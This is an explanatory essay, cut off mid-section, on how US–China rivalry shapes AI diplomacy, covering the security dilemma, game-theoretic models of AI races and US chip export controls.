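# How major-power rivalry shapes AI diplomacy and security strategy

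## What are AI diplomacy and major-power rivalry?

Governments began to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a foreign policy issue in the late 2010s, when they came to see it as a source of wealth and military strength as well as a technology to regulate. Rival states now negotiate about AI, restrict one another's access to it and plan for wars in which both sides would use it.

AI diplomacy means negotiation and other official dealings between states about AI, its uses and its risks. For example, Serbia's foreign minister, Marko Đurić, signed a joint statement on an AI partnership with the United States during the 2026 session of the United Nations General Assembly (Nova srpska politička misao, 2026). *AI at the crossroads of diplomacy* (Pajares Sangay, 2024) uses R. P. Barston's textbook definition of diplomacy: "the management of relations between states and between states and other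 actors". Barston adds that diplomats also support wars, for instance by obtaining permission for military aircraft to cross a third country's airspace. *Go with the flow* (Anagnostaki, 2026) limits the term to peaceful means. Barston's broader definition suits AI better, because talks about the technology so often turn to its military uses.

A major power is a state that can affect security and economic affairs well beyond its region. The United States is the clearest example, since its export controls (laws or licence rules that limit sales abroad) can determine which chips a data centre in the Gulf may buy. Major powers are in systemic rivalry when they have a lasting competition over relative power and the rules of the international order, rather than just a single dispute over something like a tariff or a border. The Atlantic Council's *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026* forecast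 that Washington would "double down" on exporting American AI technology to counter China. This is an example of systemic rivalry because no single settlement with Beijing would remove the reason for that policy.

A security strategy is a state's plan for protecting itself, covering armed forces, intelligence, trade restrictions and alliances. The United States publishes one, called the National Security Strategy. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, interprets the latest version as making the country's retreat from primacy official. Such a retreat seems to conflict with a drive to sell American AI to the world, unless exports are a cheaper way to keep influence than stationing troops abroad.

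Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, mostly from specialised chips such as Nvidia's. According to the consultancy Deloitte, Nvidia expected to sell $20 billion worth of AI chips for national, or "sovereign", data centres in 2025, twice the previous year's figure.

In selective cooperation, rivals agree on a few matters while competing on the rest. The classic example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which Imbrie, Daniels and Toner recall in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The two governments set up the line after the Cuban Missile Crisis but kept arming against each other. The AI talks at the 2026 US–China summits follow the same pattern.

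Rivals keep finding something to agree on partly because AI depends on research collaborations, supply chains, networks and stores of data that cross borders. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) argues that no country can separate from these entirely. Dependence does not guarantee peace, because the same supply chains can give one government power over another. Anagnostaki describes "weaponised interdependence", in which a state with a strong position in a supply network uses it to coerce the others.

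### Who is competing

Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China, largely because their companies control most AI compute. Deloitte estimated in about 2025 that companies from all other countries managed 10% of the world's AI compute. It expected that share to double by 2030, which would still leave four fifths with American and Chinese firms. The estimate classifies compute by the operating company's nationality, so a data centre in Ireland counts as American if an American firm runs it. This may be more useful than a count by location for a government that wants to know whose laws apply to the machines.

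The list of major powers is longer by other measures. Anagnostaki names the European Union alongside the United States and China as a great power in data. Pajares Sangay writes that the EU seeks influence mainly through rules and standards, that Britain seeks it by hosting political debate, and that India and Russia are emerging contenders.

Academic attention extends somewhat beyond the United States and China. Pajares Sangay reviewed 89 peer-reviewed articles on AI and diplomacy published between 2016 and April 2024. About 40% dealt mainly with geopolitics, more than with governance (28%) or AI as a working tool (18%), and their case studies centred on the EU, the United States, China and Russia, with a few on India and South Korea. The review covers only English-language articles from two databases, so it omits anything Chinese scholars have written in Chinese about the rivalry.

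### Topic, tool and environment

Researchers at DiploFoundation (Diplo), a Swiss-Maltese foundation that trains diplomats, distinguish three ways AI relates to diplomacy. AI is a topic when states negotiate about it, as they did over the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on trustworthy AI for sustainable development. It is a tool when diplomats use it in their work. It is part of the environment when it changes the conditions for all diplomacy, most importantly the balance of power between states.

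The scheme is older than Diplo's work on AI. Jovan Kurbalija, Diplo's founder and director, devised it for data, according to BIDD's *Big data*, a post in Diplo's series on data diplomacy. Diplo then held a discussion in Malta in November 2017 that produced three themes on AI, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *AI and the future of diplomacy* (2018). A full report followed, commissioned by Finland's foreign ministry. *Event Recap* (Höne and Chivot, 2019) records both the commission and the report's launch on 28 January 2019 before more than 150 people.

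Some sources use more than three headings. ITIF (2019), the Washington think tank whose Center for Data Innovation co-hosted the launch, listed human rights separately in its announcement, and Pajares Sangay adds a category for ethics, privacy and rights. Some scheme was needed, since Corneliu Bjola, writing later in 2019 in the Elcano Royal Institute's *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that academic discussion was moving slowly and lacked a clear analytical focus.

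AI is now a routine tool of diplomacy. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* describes systems that draft speeches, sort consular emails, detect early signs of conflict and simulate negotiations. Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special envoy, said in November 2026 that AI helps prepare for international negotiations, according to *Dmitrijev* (2026), a report in the Bosnian Serb newspaper Glas Srpske.

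Rivalry between major powers affects AI as a topic of diplomacy and as part of the diplomatic environment much more than it affects AI as a diplomatic tool. A consulate that sorts its email with a language model would do so even if its government had no adversary. But what that government is willing to negotiate, and how it reacts when another state acquires more compute, depend heavily on which states it fears.

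The categories of tool, topic and environment overlap. The Belfer Center expects any foreign service that is slow to adopt AI to lose influence over the next five years, which would make AI part of the environment in which diplomats work as well as a tool they use. Topic and environment overlap too. Pajares Sangay reports from the Diplo study that states which move early on technical standards may gain a competitive advantage, so a meeting about standards is also a contest for position and more than a technical discussion.

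### Data and oil

Kurbalija's best-known contribution on the changing environment is his comparison of data to oil. Anagnostaki traces the slogan "data is the new oil" to Clive Humby, but Kurbalija drew out its consequences for diplomacy, starting from a remark in *The Economist* that nobody yet feared wars over data as they had long feared wars over oil.

Pajares Sangay cites this argument as "Kurbalija, 2024", from a post on Diplo's website about big data, geopolitics and negotiation, but it is at least six years older. *Big Data and Pricing Analytics Are Rewriting the Negotiation Rules*, a business article by Terisa that looks ahead to 2018, quotes the passage about oil and data and names Kurbalija as its author. HuffPost ran a shorter version with the same opening quotation and three headings. Its writer had read the *Economist* article "a few days ago", and *The Economist* published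 that article in early May 2017. A number in the HuffPost page's web address, if it is a timestamp, corresponds to 11 May 2017. Most likely, Kurbalija wrote both versions in the spring of 2017 and one was later given a newer date.

The HuffPost version argues that because data now fuels the economy, access to the main internet cables matters to a country's place in world politics much as access to oil pipelines once did. It also predicts that a country's standing will depend on whether it has companies that are good at using data, and that diplomats will have to negotiate about cybersecurity, privacy and digital commerce together with private firms, since firms handle most of the data. It mentions AI only once, beside data mining, as a tool that might save diplomats time on their reports.

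The text was a forecast about data, made before ChatGPT existed. It cannot serve as an observation about AI rivalry in 2024, although the thesis's reference list makes it look like one.

The part of the comparison that likens cables to pipelines has held up rather well. Cables, like oil tankers, pass through a few narrow places, and a state that controls a landing point or a large data centre can use it to bargain. The World Economic Forum's *3 reasons why data is not the new oil* (2019) asks whether fibre-optic cables are the new pipelines and answers "only to a point", which seems about right.

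The half about oil itself is weaker. Unlike oil, which is gone once burned, data can be analysed and sold repeatedly, as the Hinrich Foundation's *Geopolitics and the race for data supremacy* (2022) points out. The foundation concludes that data is therefore worth more than oil. That may be true, but a more valuable resource does not necessarily give its holder more leverage. An oil embargo has force because it leaves the importer with less oil. A dataset that has leaked or been copied can no longer be embargoed, and its first owner has lost only the advantage of exclusive access.

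Data is generally plentiful. Anagnostaki cites estimates that the world generated 18 zettabytes in 2016 and 181 in 2025 (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Some datasets, such as a country's medical records or a large platform's logs, remain hard to get. But states that want to build advanced AI are limited more by the supply of chips and of people who can design them and train models on them. Chips cannot be copied like files, and experienced engineers take years to train and can work in only one place at a time. Governments therefore restrict hardware more than data.

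American officials have since applied the oil comparison to compute and minerals, which are scarce, instead of data. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) opens with a December 2025 statement by Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary for economic affairs, about Pax Silica, an American initiative to build AI supply chains with aligned partners. Helberg said that if the twentieth century ran on oil and steel, "the 21st century runs on compute and the ...".

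The oil comparison also understates data's importance to security. *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty*, a paper on the EU's role in digital governance, pairs "new oil" for the economic uses of data with "new plutonium" for its uses in security. The second phrase reflects that data is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Images that teach a delivery drone to recognise a doorway can help teach a military drone to do the same, so a government worried about a rival's army has reason to worry about that rival's ordinary technology firms too. Oil also has military uses, but a large dataset, unlike a shipment of oil, may reveal a great deal about the seller's citizens.

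### What Kurbalija says now

In 2017, Kurbalija counted strong data companies as an asset to the country that had them. He now treats them as a danger to everyone else, and possibly to that country's own citizens. In an interview with the Geneva broadcaster Léman Bleu, summarised in Digital Watch's *Kurbalija*, he warns that control over AI and data is concentrating in a few corporations and that people's collective knowledge may end up "privatised, commodified, and sold back to us".

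He went further in a forecast of 8 January 2026, recorded in Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026). He said that data is "just ingredients" and that the real battle is over knowledge, meaning the insights and reflections that people give an AI system when it summarises their meetings or answers their questions. He expected digital life to keep fragmenting around the United States, China and potentially the EU, and economic security to merge with traditional security. He also named open-source AI, which others may download and adapt, as one of the main fields of geostrategic competition. He was not announcing a complete split. Digital Watch notes in its newsletter on the forecast that the world still has an integrated internet.

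AI models improved a great deal during 2026, although Kurbalija had said in January that large language models had reached a plateau and that more chips would not help. The improvement also weakens his claim that AI was becoming a commodity that an organisation could take off the shelf and run on its own servers, since a buyer of last year's model gets last year's abilities. Both claims, if true, would have counted against the idea of an AI race, because rival governments would have had much less reason to compete for chips.

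### Where the "key drivers" claim comes from

The introduction to Pajares Sangay's bachelor's thesis states, as if it were an established finding, that competition and collaboration are "key drivers" of diplomatic relations and security strategies, and cites Imbrie, Daniels and Toner. The thesis's executive summary, *AI and Diplomacy*, words the claim differently and cites Kurbalija as well. It identifies the geopolitical impact of AI, "amidst systemic rivalry among major powers", as the driver, working through competition and collaboration.

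The introduction describes relations between states as shaping what they do about AI, while the summary describes AI as changing those relations. The review of 89 articles cannot show which causal claim is right, because it sorts the articles by subject and does not test causation.

In their CSET brief, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner examine how policymakers can reveal their own intentions about AI and judge those of others. They worry that "the risks of miscalculation and inadvertent escalation will grow" as governments and companies compete to deploy more capable systems. They recommend costly signals, which are statements or actions that would leave the sender worse off if it backed down. They describe geopolitical competition as intensifying, but they take this as the setting of the problem and do not show that rivalry drives diplomacy.

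## Why can rivals fail to restrain an AI race that worries them both?

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a study of competing AI firms, opens with this exchange and suggests that its model may also fit the United States and China. Enforcement is even harder between governments than between firms, because governments have no court above them to enforce a deal. International relations theorists explained much of this difficulty decades ago, when they were writing about navies and territory.

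### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars. States seldom have such harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon.

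Rivals can fail to restrain an AI race even if neither wants conquest. Jervis borrows Rousseau's story of a stag hunt, in which hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a smaller meal, and the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay has a reason to chase the rabbit. Voicing that doubt makes things worse, because the others then expect the doubter to leave.

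Jervis found real officials ranking their options in much this way. In a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, W. G. Nicholson compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he favoured building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. An AI strategy based only on being ahead, behind or level similarly omits the possibility that both sides hold back.

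Jervis argues that the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. AI largely fails the second condition because the same chips can train a model to find flaws in a country's own software or to exploit flaws in a rival's, and the building that houses them looks the same from outside either way. Because AI and the data behind it have both civilian and military uses, a promise to limit only military AI would do little to solve the problem.

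### Misreading the rival

Leaders who do not know they are in a security dilemma make it worse. They assume the other side can see their peaceful intentions, so they take its reaction as proof of aggression. Jervis gives an example from the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson implied that a Soviet objection could only be evidence of guilt. Acheson said that any nation which thought the treaty was against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth".

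Underestimating a rival's hostility can do more harm than overestimating it. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as someone with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. A government therefore cannot solve the problem of judging a rival's intentions by always assuming the best.

Leaders have poor evidence for these judgements about AI. In 1910 an attaché could count battleships, but a company may use its strongest model internally for months before any outsider sees it. Private ownership also makes it unclear whose intentions matter. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman Go-playing program. They consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company's work can therefore alarm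 Beijing even if Washington neither ordered nor paid for it. The researchers' view has some basis, since the US government has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts for military uses of AI.

Mistakes may be harder to excuse when automated weapons make them. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes research suggesting that, in a crisis, national security experts are less forgiving of an error by an AI-directed system than of one by a person. They may want to punish the rival for handing the decision to a machine.

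Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that rivals don't simply tell each other the truth because states have private information about their strength and resolve, and good reasons to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russian error, because the Russians had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and a convincing account of Japan's war plan might have ruined the plan. A country that leads in AI has a similar problem, because the most convincing proof of its lead might also help its rival catch up.

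### Promises when power is shifting

Even if each side knows everything about the other, they may still fail to agree because of a commitment problem, in which one side cannot easily trust a promise that the other may later have reason and power to break. Fearon's main case is a declining state that faces a rising one. The rising state would like to promise to stay moderate, but everyone can see that it will demand more once it is strong. The declining state may then fight early, although both would do better with a deal. It may do so even if it expects no later attack because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" after the rival has grown.

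Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift must be. Two states bargain over territory, and a war would destroy a share *d* of its value. The rising state's chance of winning a war will go up by Δ in the next period. If both states care enough about the future, bargaining breaks down when

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*.

Bargaining can fail when the declining state would gain more by fighting now instead of later than the war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, this condition holds once the rising state's chance of winning jumps by more than 25 percentage points. If a change of the same total size is spread over many periods, a deal remains possible because the rising state can still offer enough at each step to keep the peace.

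War is the extreme outcome, and Fearon thinks this logic usually works together with other causes. But it can also undermine a more modest agreement, such as a mutual limit on training large models. A state that expects to fall behind has to consider whether its rival will still keep the agreement once it is ahead. Better models can speed up the research that produces their successors, so a small lead in AI may compound into a large one, the kind of fast shift Powell's condition describes. Patell and Guest treat this as a possibility and leave open whether any lead could become decisive. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, rates commitment problems as a greater danger than private information.

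Patell and Guest add that intentions can change as power shifts. The officials who sign an agreement leave office, and those who stay may want more once they can get it. A government that promises restraint must also hold its companies to the promise, and they may have strong financial reasons to break it. Inspectors could report what a rival is doing today, but not what it will want after it has pulled ahead.

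### A two-state game

A simple game shows that restraint depends heavily on what states expect to gain. States A and B each choose to restrain their AI development or to race, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are symmetric.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **A races** | 4 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, if B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better by one point in both cases, so A races whatever it believes about B. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3.

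The lone racer's payoff might be 2 rather than 4, because a hurried system may fail or provoke an attack. State A's best reply to restraint is then restraint (3 against 2), but its best reply to racing is still racing (1 against 0). The game becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone.

A's choice now depends on *p*, the probability that B restrains. On average, restraint is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint does at least as well when *p* is at least one half. At *p* = 0.6, restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. At *p* = 0.4, restraint is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4. Two states with the same interests may therefore race or hold back depending on what each believes about the other. What each thinks the other believes also matters. If B's leaders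 learn that A puts the probability at 0.4, they know that A will race, and so they race as well.

The one-half threshold depends on the payoffs. If a state that restrains itself alone gets 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold falls to one third. This fits Jervis's view that fear of being exploited is the main driver of the security dilemma, and it suggests that a state can risk trusting its rival more if it can survive being cheated. If the lone racer gets 2.5 instead of 2, the threshold rises to two thirds.

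Much of the disagreement about AI races is over how a state would fare if it raced while its rival held back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous that states face a "trust dilemma", also known as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) arrives at a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, reasoning that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control over AI a later one. The formula has no term for disaster, so a state that slows down for safety can only lose. That result follows from how the formula is constructed and is not evidence of what governments value.

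In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation paper, Root (2026) models competition between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries sabotage each other, then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse or systems that pursue the wrong goals.

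Fearon doubts that a pure stag hunt, in which both states prefer mutual restraint and lack only assurance about each other, would keep two states from cooperating for long. They can talk, and it seems "farfetched" that two governments would fail to work it out. This is a good objection to treating trust as the whole problem, but it is weaker if neither government can be sure that the other prefers mutual restraint. A state that would gain more by racing alone has every reason to claim that it prefers mutual restraint.

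The game leaves out a good deal, including whether governments see themselves as racing at all, which some critics dispute. It also has only two players. Suppose that restraint pays only if every rival restrains, and that each does so independently with probability 0.8. The chance that all of them restrain is 80% with one rival and 51% with three, but with four it falls to 41%, which is below the threshold. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models two identical players, but acknowledges that private firms and smaller states may be in the race too.

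States also face this choice repeatedly, which can sustain restraint. With the original payoffs, a state that races alone gains one point in that round but loses two in every later round if the other side then races permanently. Restraint can last as long as both states value the next round at least a third as much as the present one. Fearon's counterexample is a pair of gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition does not help them, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate in a later round. Whether it helps with AI depends on how far a single round could settle the contest.

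Finally, each state contains more than one player. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A government might want to slow its race with the other superpower while its own companies speed up theirs.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a race model that many later papers extend or criticise. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

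A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range of team capabilities is μ, and a high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. With μ = 2, for example, a team gains one point by dropping every precaution, while capabilities can differ by up to two points.

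When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

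Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability and in which they know everyone's. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A race with more teams is more dangerous because each team is less likely to win. Each team therefore has less to lose by cutting precautions, but cutting them gives it the same edge as before.

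More information raises the danger because teams can tell when taking a risk would benefit them. A team that knows nothing sets its precautions for an average race, but one that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting them. When every team knows everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader takes a tenth of full precautions and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

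Lower enmity reduces the risk. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, the 33% and 42% in the table fall to 19% and 23%. The two main results also have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, because only weak teams take risks and they seldom win against many rivals. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. When both enmity and μ are low, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

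The result about information is not a reliable argument against inspections, though it can look like one. Teams in this model choose only once and learn about one another's ability, not their precautions, so they cannot see a rival slow down and do the same. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* that questions of observation and coordination over time do not arise in a static race. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

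### Race models from 2026

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) adapt the model to two states that may differ in strength. Each state can pause, with no risk of catastrophe, or race, with a 15% risk. Depending on the numbers used, both pause, both race, or the stronger state pauses while the weaker one races to catch up. In a fourth case, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in the stag hunt. Racing is most likely when the states are nearly equal in strength. Pausing becomes easier when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible.

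Roussel and colleagues also let the harm from a catastrophe far exceed the value of victory. On the 2013 scale this would look much like low enmity, since losing to a rival seems mild compared with ruin. The more important change is therefore that states choose between pausing and racing instead of choosing how much precaution to take. The paper's argument that a moratorium is becoming more likely is less well supported. It relies on expert statements, opinion polls and government actions, which are only indirect evidence of what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

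*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not, so a danger that both firms consider small does not restrain them. If the risk is high, the firms can keep pace with safety research, and racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible.

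The boundaries of the middle zone depend on three numbers: the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed (*g*), the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit (α), and the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it (β). The zone runs from (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, that is from 0.5 to 1. At a risk of 0.9, near the top of that zone, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down for a while against a rival that never stops racing, and 0.3448 if it races at once. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going. On balance, faster safety research and greater patience favour restraint.

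Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If firms can hide new capabilities for six months and *g* is 0.5, a firm that cheats can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. In the middle zone, restraint may then survive only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from revealing their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator, because this tells each firm whether the other is still holding back and lets it respond. The 2013 result, which seems to contradict this, concerns a different kind of information.

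Partial transparency may still backfire. *Racing to Ruin* models a case where stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. In between, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and faster detection can at first do harm because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping early makes sense again only once detection is fast enough. Fudenberg and Koh modelled profit-maximising firms, so for governments their result is more a warning about partial transparency than a prediction.

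*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter the race, each devotes a larger share to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. However, if one firm can convincingly commit itself to caution, the others should slow down too.

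In the model, when there are fewer competitors than the critical number, extra resources make a firm's AGI arrive sooner and also make it less likely to end in catastrophe, because the firm can do more safety work. If the same holds for states, and only two or three are serious contenders, a government that tries to win by denying its rival compute may delay the rival's AI but make it more dangerous.

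## How do rivals use chips, models and data against each other?

To hold back a rival's AI, a government needs to control something the rival lacks and cannot quickly replace. The United States controls advanced chips, while China controls rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Each government restricts the other's access to what it controls and tries to depend less on what the other controls. Models are harder to restrict than chips or metals because anyone who can question a model can learn from its answers.

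### The balance of strength in late 2026

*The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Andrew Imbrie, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, CSET, January 2020) was an early comparison of the United States and China. Comparative advantage is still more useful here than a single ranking, because a country can lead in one ingredient of AI while depending on its rival for another.

The American advantage is largest in compute. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding 2026), a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, puts the United States well ahead in hardware and software. Nvidia was selling millions of AI chips a year in June 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would make no more than 200,000 that year.

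That lead depends partly on other countries. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML. The Dutch government does not let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, so Chinese factories have to make AI chips with older equipment, which is slower and wastes more silicon.

China leads the United States in electricity and minerals. It generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than twice the American total, so it can make up for less efficient chips by using more power. It also refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths. The balance in research talent is less clear. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47% of leading AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, but 42% worked in the United States and only 28% in China. The American advantage in talent therefore depends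 on immigration, though these figures are now four years old.

American companies offer the strongest publicly available models, while Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. One of these is Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) writes that its release compressed a year of unsettled American policy debate into one news cycle. Export controls cannot recall a model once its parameters are public, whether the model is American or Chinese.

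Estimates of the American lead over China in models range from almost nothing to more than half a year. A Stanford University report found that the performance gap between the top models had "effectively closed", as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) noted in April. In January, the research group Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

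Much of this disagreement comes from method. Researchers can compare the best scores on a given date, or the dates on which each country's models first reached a given score. Suppose the best American model scores 80 on some test and the best Chinese model has just scored 76. The four-point gap is small, but if an American model first reached 76 eight months ago, Chinese developers are eight months behind.

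Lags measured in months are also hard to compare over time, because if progress doubles in speed, a seven-month lag covers twice as much improvement as before. The result also depends on the choice of tests, since a developer can tune a model to do well on public ones. Outsiders also cannot include in the comparison models that companies use internally but have not released.

Harding quotes analysts who think the United States has 24 to 36 months before China's AI industry stops being short of compute, or until between September 2028 and September 2029 if counted from the date of Harding's brief. This estimate is about chip supply, so it is compatible with a US lead of only a few months in models.

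### How an export control works

According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to regulate technology exports to protect national security, mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides on licences.

BIS begins with a performance threshold, based mainly on a chip's total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). Multiplying by length stops designers from escaping the control by using shorter numbers, which chips can process faster.

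Since January 2026, BIS has treated chips bound for China differently depending on whether they fall below two limits. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives these as a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read stored data) of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The figures below are calculated from the manufacturers' specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Policy on licences for China |
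|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X is under the performance limit by less than 1%. BIS probably set the limit to fit products the president had already decided to allow, rather than working out what level of performance would be dangerous.

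A chip above the basic control threshold needs a licence, and the review policy largely determines whether BIS grants it. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason for an exception. Under case-by-case review, the applicant has a real chance but must meet conditions. For H200-class chips, BIS (2026) requires that production for China does not take factory capacity from American customers, that the buyer has adequate security procedures, and that an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips.

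American law also applies to goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan with American technology can need an American licence, so the US government can restrict its sale even if it never enters the United States.

Enforcement depends heavily on sellers. According to the law firm Reed Smith, BIS guidance from May 2025 lists warning signs that a buyer may be a front, such as a sudden jump in orders, a residential address, or a data centre that lacks the equipment to run the chips. This approach is weak because the seller usually knows its first customer much better than the third or fourth owner.

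### Four years of American chip rules

BIS introduced its main controls on AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading chip whose connections to other chips were slow enough to stay under the limit. A year later, BIS changed the threshold to cover the H800. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, reported at the time that BIS also added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to its list of restricted firms, so foundries needed a licence to make chips for them.

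The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. GAO describes it as a framework for controlling the worldwide spread of advanced AI, with licences for chips and for model weights (a model's trained parameters). The weight controls covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

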